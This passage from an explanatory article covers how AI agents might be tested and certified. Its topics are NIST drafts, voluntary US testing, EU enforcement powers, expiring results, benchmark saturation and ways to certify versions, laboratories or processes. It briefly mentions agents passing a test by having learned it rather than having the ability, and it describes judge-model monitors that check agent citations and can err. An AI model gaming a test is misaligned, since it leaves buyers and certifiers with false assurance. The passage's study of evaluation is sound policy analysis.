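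Other guidance already relies on this draft. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which sets out the international network's advice, refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for the additional problems agents raise.

NIST is also preparing a proposal for a general standard on AI testing. Its outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), distinguishes testing from verification and validation. Testing determines a measurable characteristic by a strictly specified procedure. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A refund agent might pass verification because it correctly follows a rule to reject claims after 30 days, but it could still fail validation if the shop's customers have a legal right to 60 days.

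The proposal is still far from becoming a standard. On 30 July 2026, NIST listed only an outline for it, while a companion proposal on documenting models and data had a full public draft. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, says the group is working on the text of both. NIST plans to send the testing draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in ISO and IEC's joint work on AI. If that committee proposes it and the international subcommittee, SC 42, accepts it, the usual process of drafting and consensus begins, in which NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor.

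NIST considers testing methods too unsettled to specify in detail, so a finished standard would help organisations choose their own tests instead of prescribing an equivalent of the stairs test for agents. The outline takes its structure from two standards that don't set a success rate an agent must reach: ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, on the general concepts of software testing.

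In November, NIST opened comments on further guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and will accept them until 22 February 2027. SI stands for superintelligence, and uplift means how much a system increases what people can do.

#### Voluntary tests and legal powers

The US government also tests models itself, but companies choose whether to take part. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, the programme with hidden data, is open to any model that can connect to it and meet its criteria, according to PYMNTS. The programme grades a model's test performance but does not certify that the model is fit for a particular use.

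In August, the White House finished a separate framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). At the time, the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A buyer can't tell what passing such a test means without knowing what it measures.

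An agreement between NIST's AI centre and the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, is closer to the robot model. The centre will support evaluation when the government buys AI for USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. Such a large buyer could make developers report results on common tests without a new law, as the robot purchases did.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). These are legal powers to investigate and enforce, so the absence of a restriction doesn't certify a model's quality.

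On 4 December, the US Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

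Private certifiers may move faster. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known group called The Box Commons, urges NIST to address evaluation for certification, because test results increasingly influence credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance. A buyer offered a private certificate for an agent should ask which version the certifier tested, on which tasks, with what pass mark, and who paid for the test.

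### When does a result expire?

NIST calls robot data "short-lived" because the technology keeps changing. This is one reason NIST prefers a broad, quick suite to a long study of one ability. But a robot's result can stay useful for years to a squad that still owns the same configuration. A robot with little wear and no modifications should still climb the stairs it climbed when new.

Agents change much faster. Scaffold updates can come daily, and new versions of both leading models appeared between Epoch AI's October and November reports on its staff's work. A tested agent could become out of date within the 60 days NIST allowed for comments on AI 800-2.

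Suppose a developer releases a new version of an agent every eight weeks. If certification takes 12 weeks, the developer will have replaced each version before its certificate arrives. If certification takes one week, each version could have a valid certificate for seven of its eight weeks as the latest release. A fast test of moderate quality may therefore be more useful for agents than a thorough one that takes months.

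A result can also expire while the agent stays the same. The outline for NIST's testing standard describes evaluation results as generally "time-bound", particularly so for AI because the surroundings change and some systems keep learning. A refund agent that passed in June may fail in December because the shop has changed its returns policy or customers have found a new way to trick the agent.

Saturation, when scores crowd near the top of a test, is a different problem. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). That rise took 14 months, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take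 18 months to start.

The 97.6% is still a true result, and a saturated test can serve as a minimum standard that catches defective products. For example, a certifier might want every product to pass a test of whether agents keep customers' passwords private. It would have to keep checking that agents pass because they protect passwords and not because they have learned the test.

A sensible certificate would therefore expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the configuration changes or the certifier withdraws the test. A small change might require only the shorter check that NIST uses for returning robots.

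### A version, a laboratory or a process

The most precise certificate covers one version of an agent in one configuration. A buyer can see exactly what the certifier tested and, if the model's weights are available to download, check that the files match. But such a certificate can discourage improvements. Fixing a security hole creates a new version, so a developer who finds one a week after certification may delay the fix to keep the certificate. The certifier could allow urgent repairs for a short period while it reruns the most relevant tests, though the repaired agent would not be fully tested during that time.

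Accrediting laboratories avoids a new approval for every release, because a competent laboratory would remain competent when the next model came out. An accreditation body could inspect a laboratory's records and check how often it correctly grades saved agent attempts whose correct grades are already known. This works best when laboratories have a settled method to follow, which most agent tests lack. Accreditation also does not assess any particular agent, and a developer could still hire several accredited laboratories and publish only the best result.

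A certifier could instead examine how the developer tests and releases agents. Independent bodies already certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, and such a certificate can remain valid through many releases. A process certificate might require a developer to run the same tests before each release, investigate failures and tell customers about important changes. But a developer can follow a good process and still release a bad agent. Robot buyers don't rely on a factory's quality control alone, which is why NIST recommends testing the robot that arrives.

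Process certificates would be stronger if they also required checks while the agent is working. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* describes experimental checks for agents that write research reports from a fixed set of documents. For each citation, a judge model checks whether the source supports the claim, whether the agent has left out important qualifications and whether it has presented a narrow finding as a broad one. If a source says that a drug "suggests" a benefit and the agent writes that it "proves" one, the check should flag the sentence. These checks apply to the version currently running, even if it was just released. They can also be wrong, because the judge is a model too, and they would be harder to build for an agent that negotiates with customers and has no fixed set of documents to check against.
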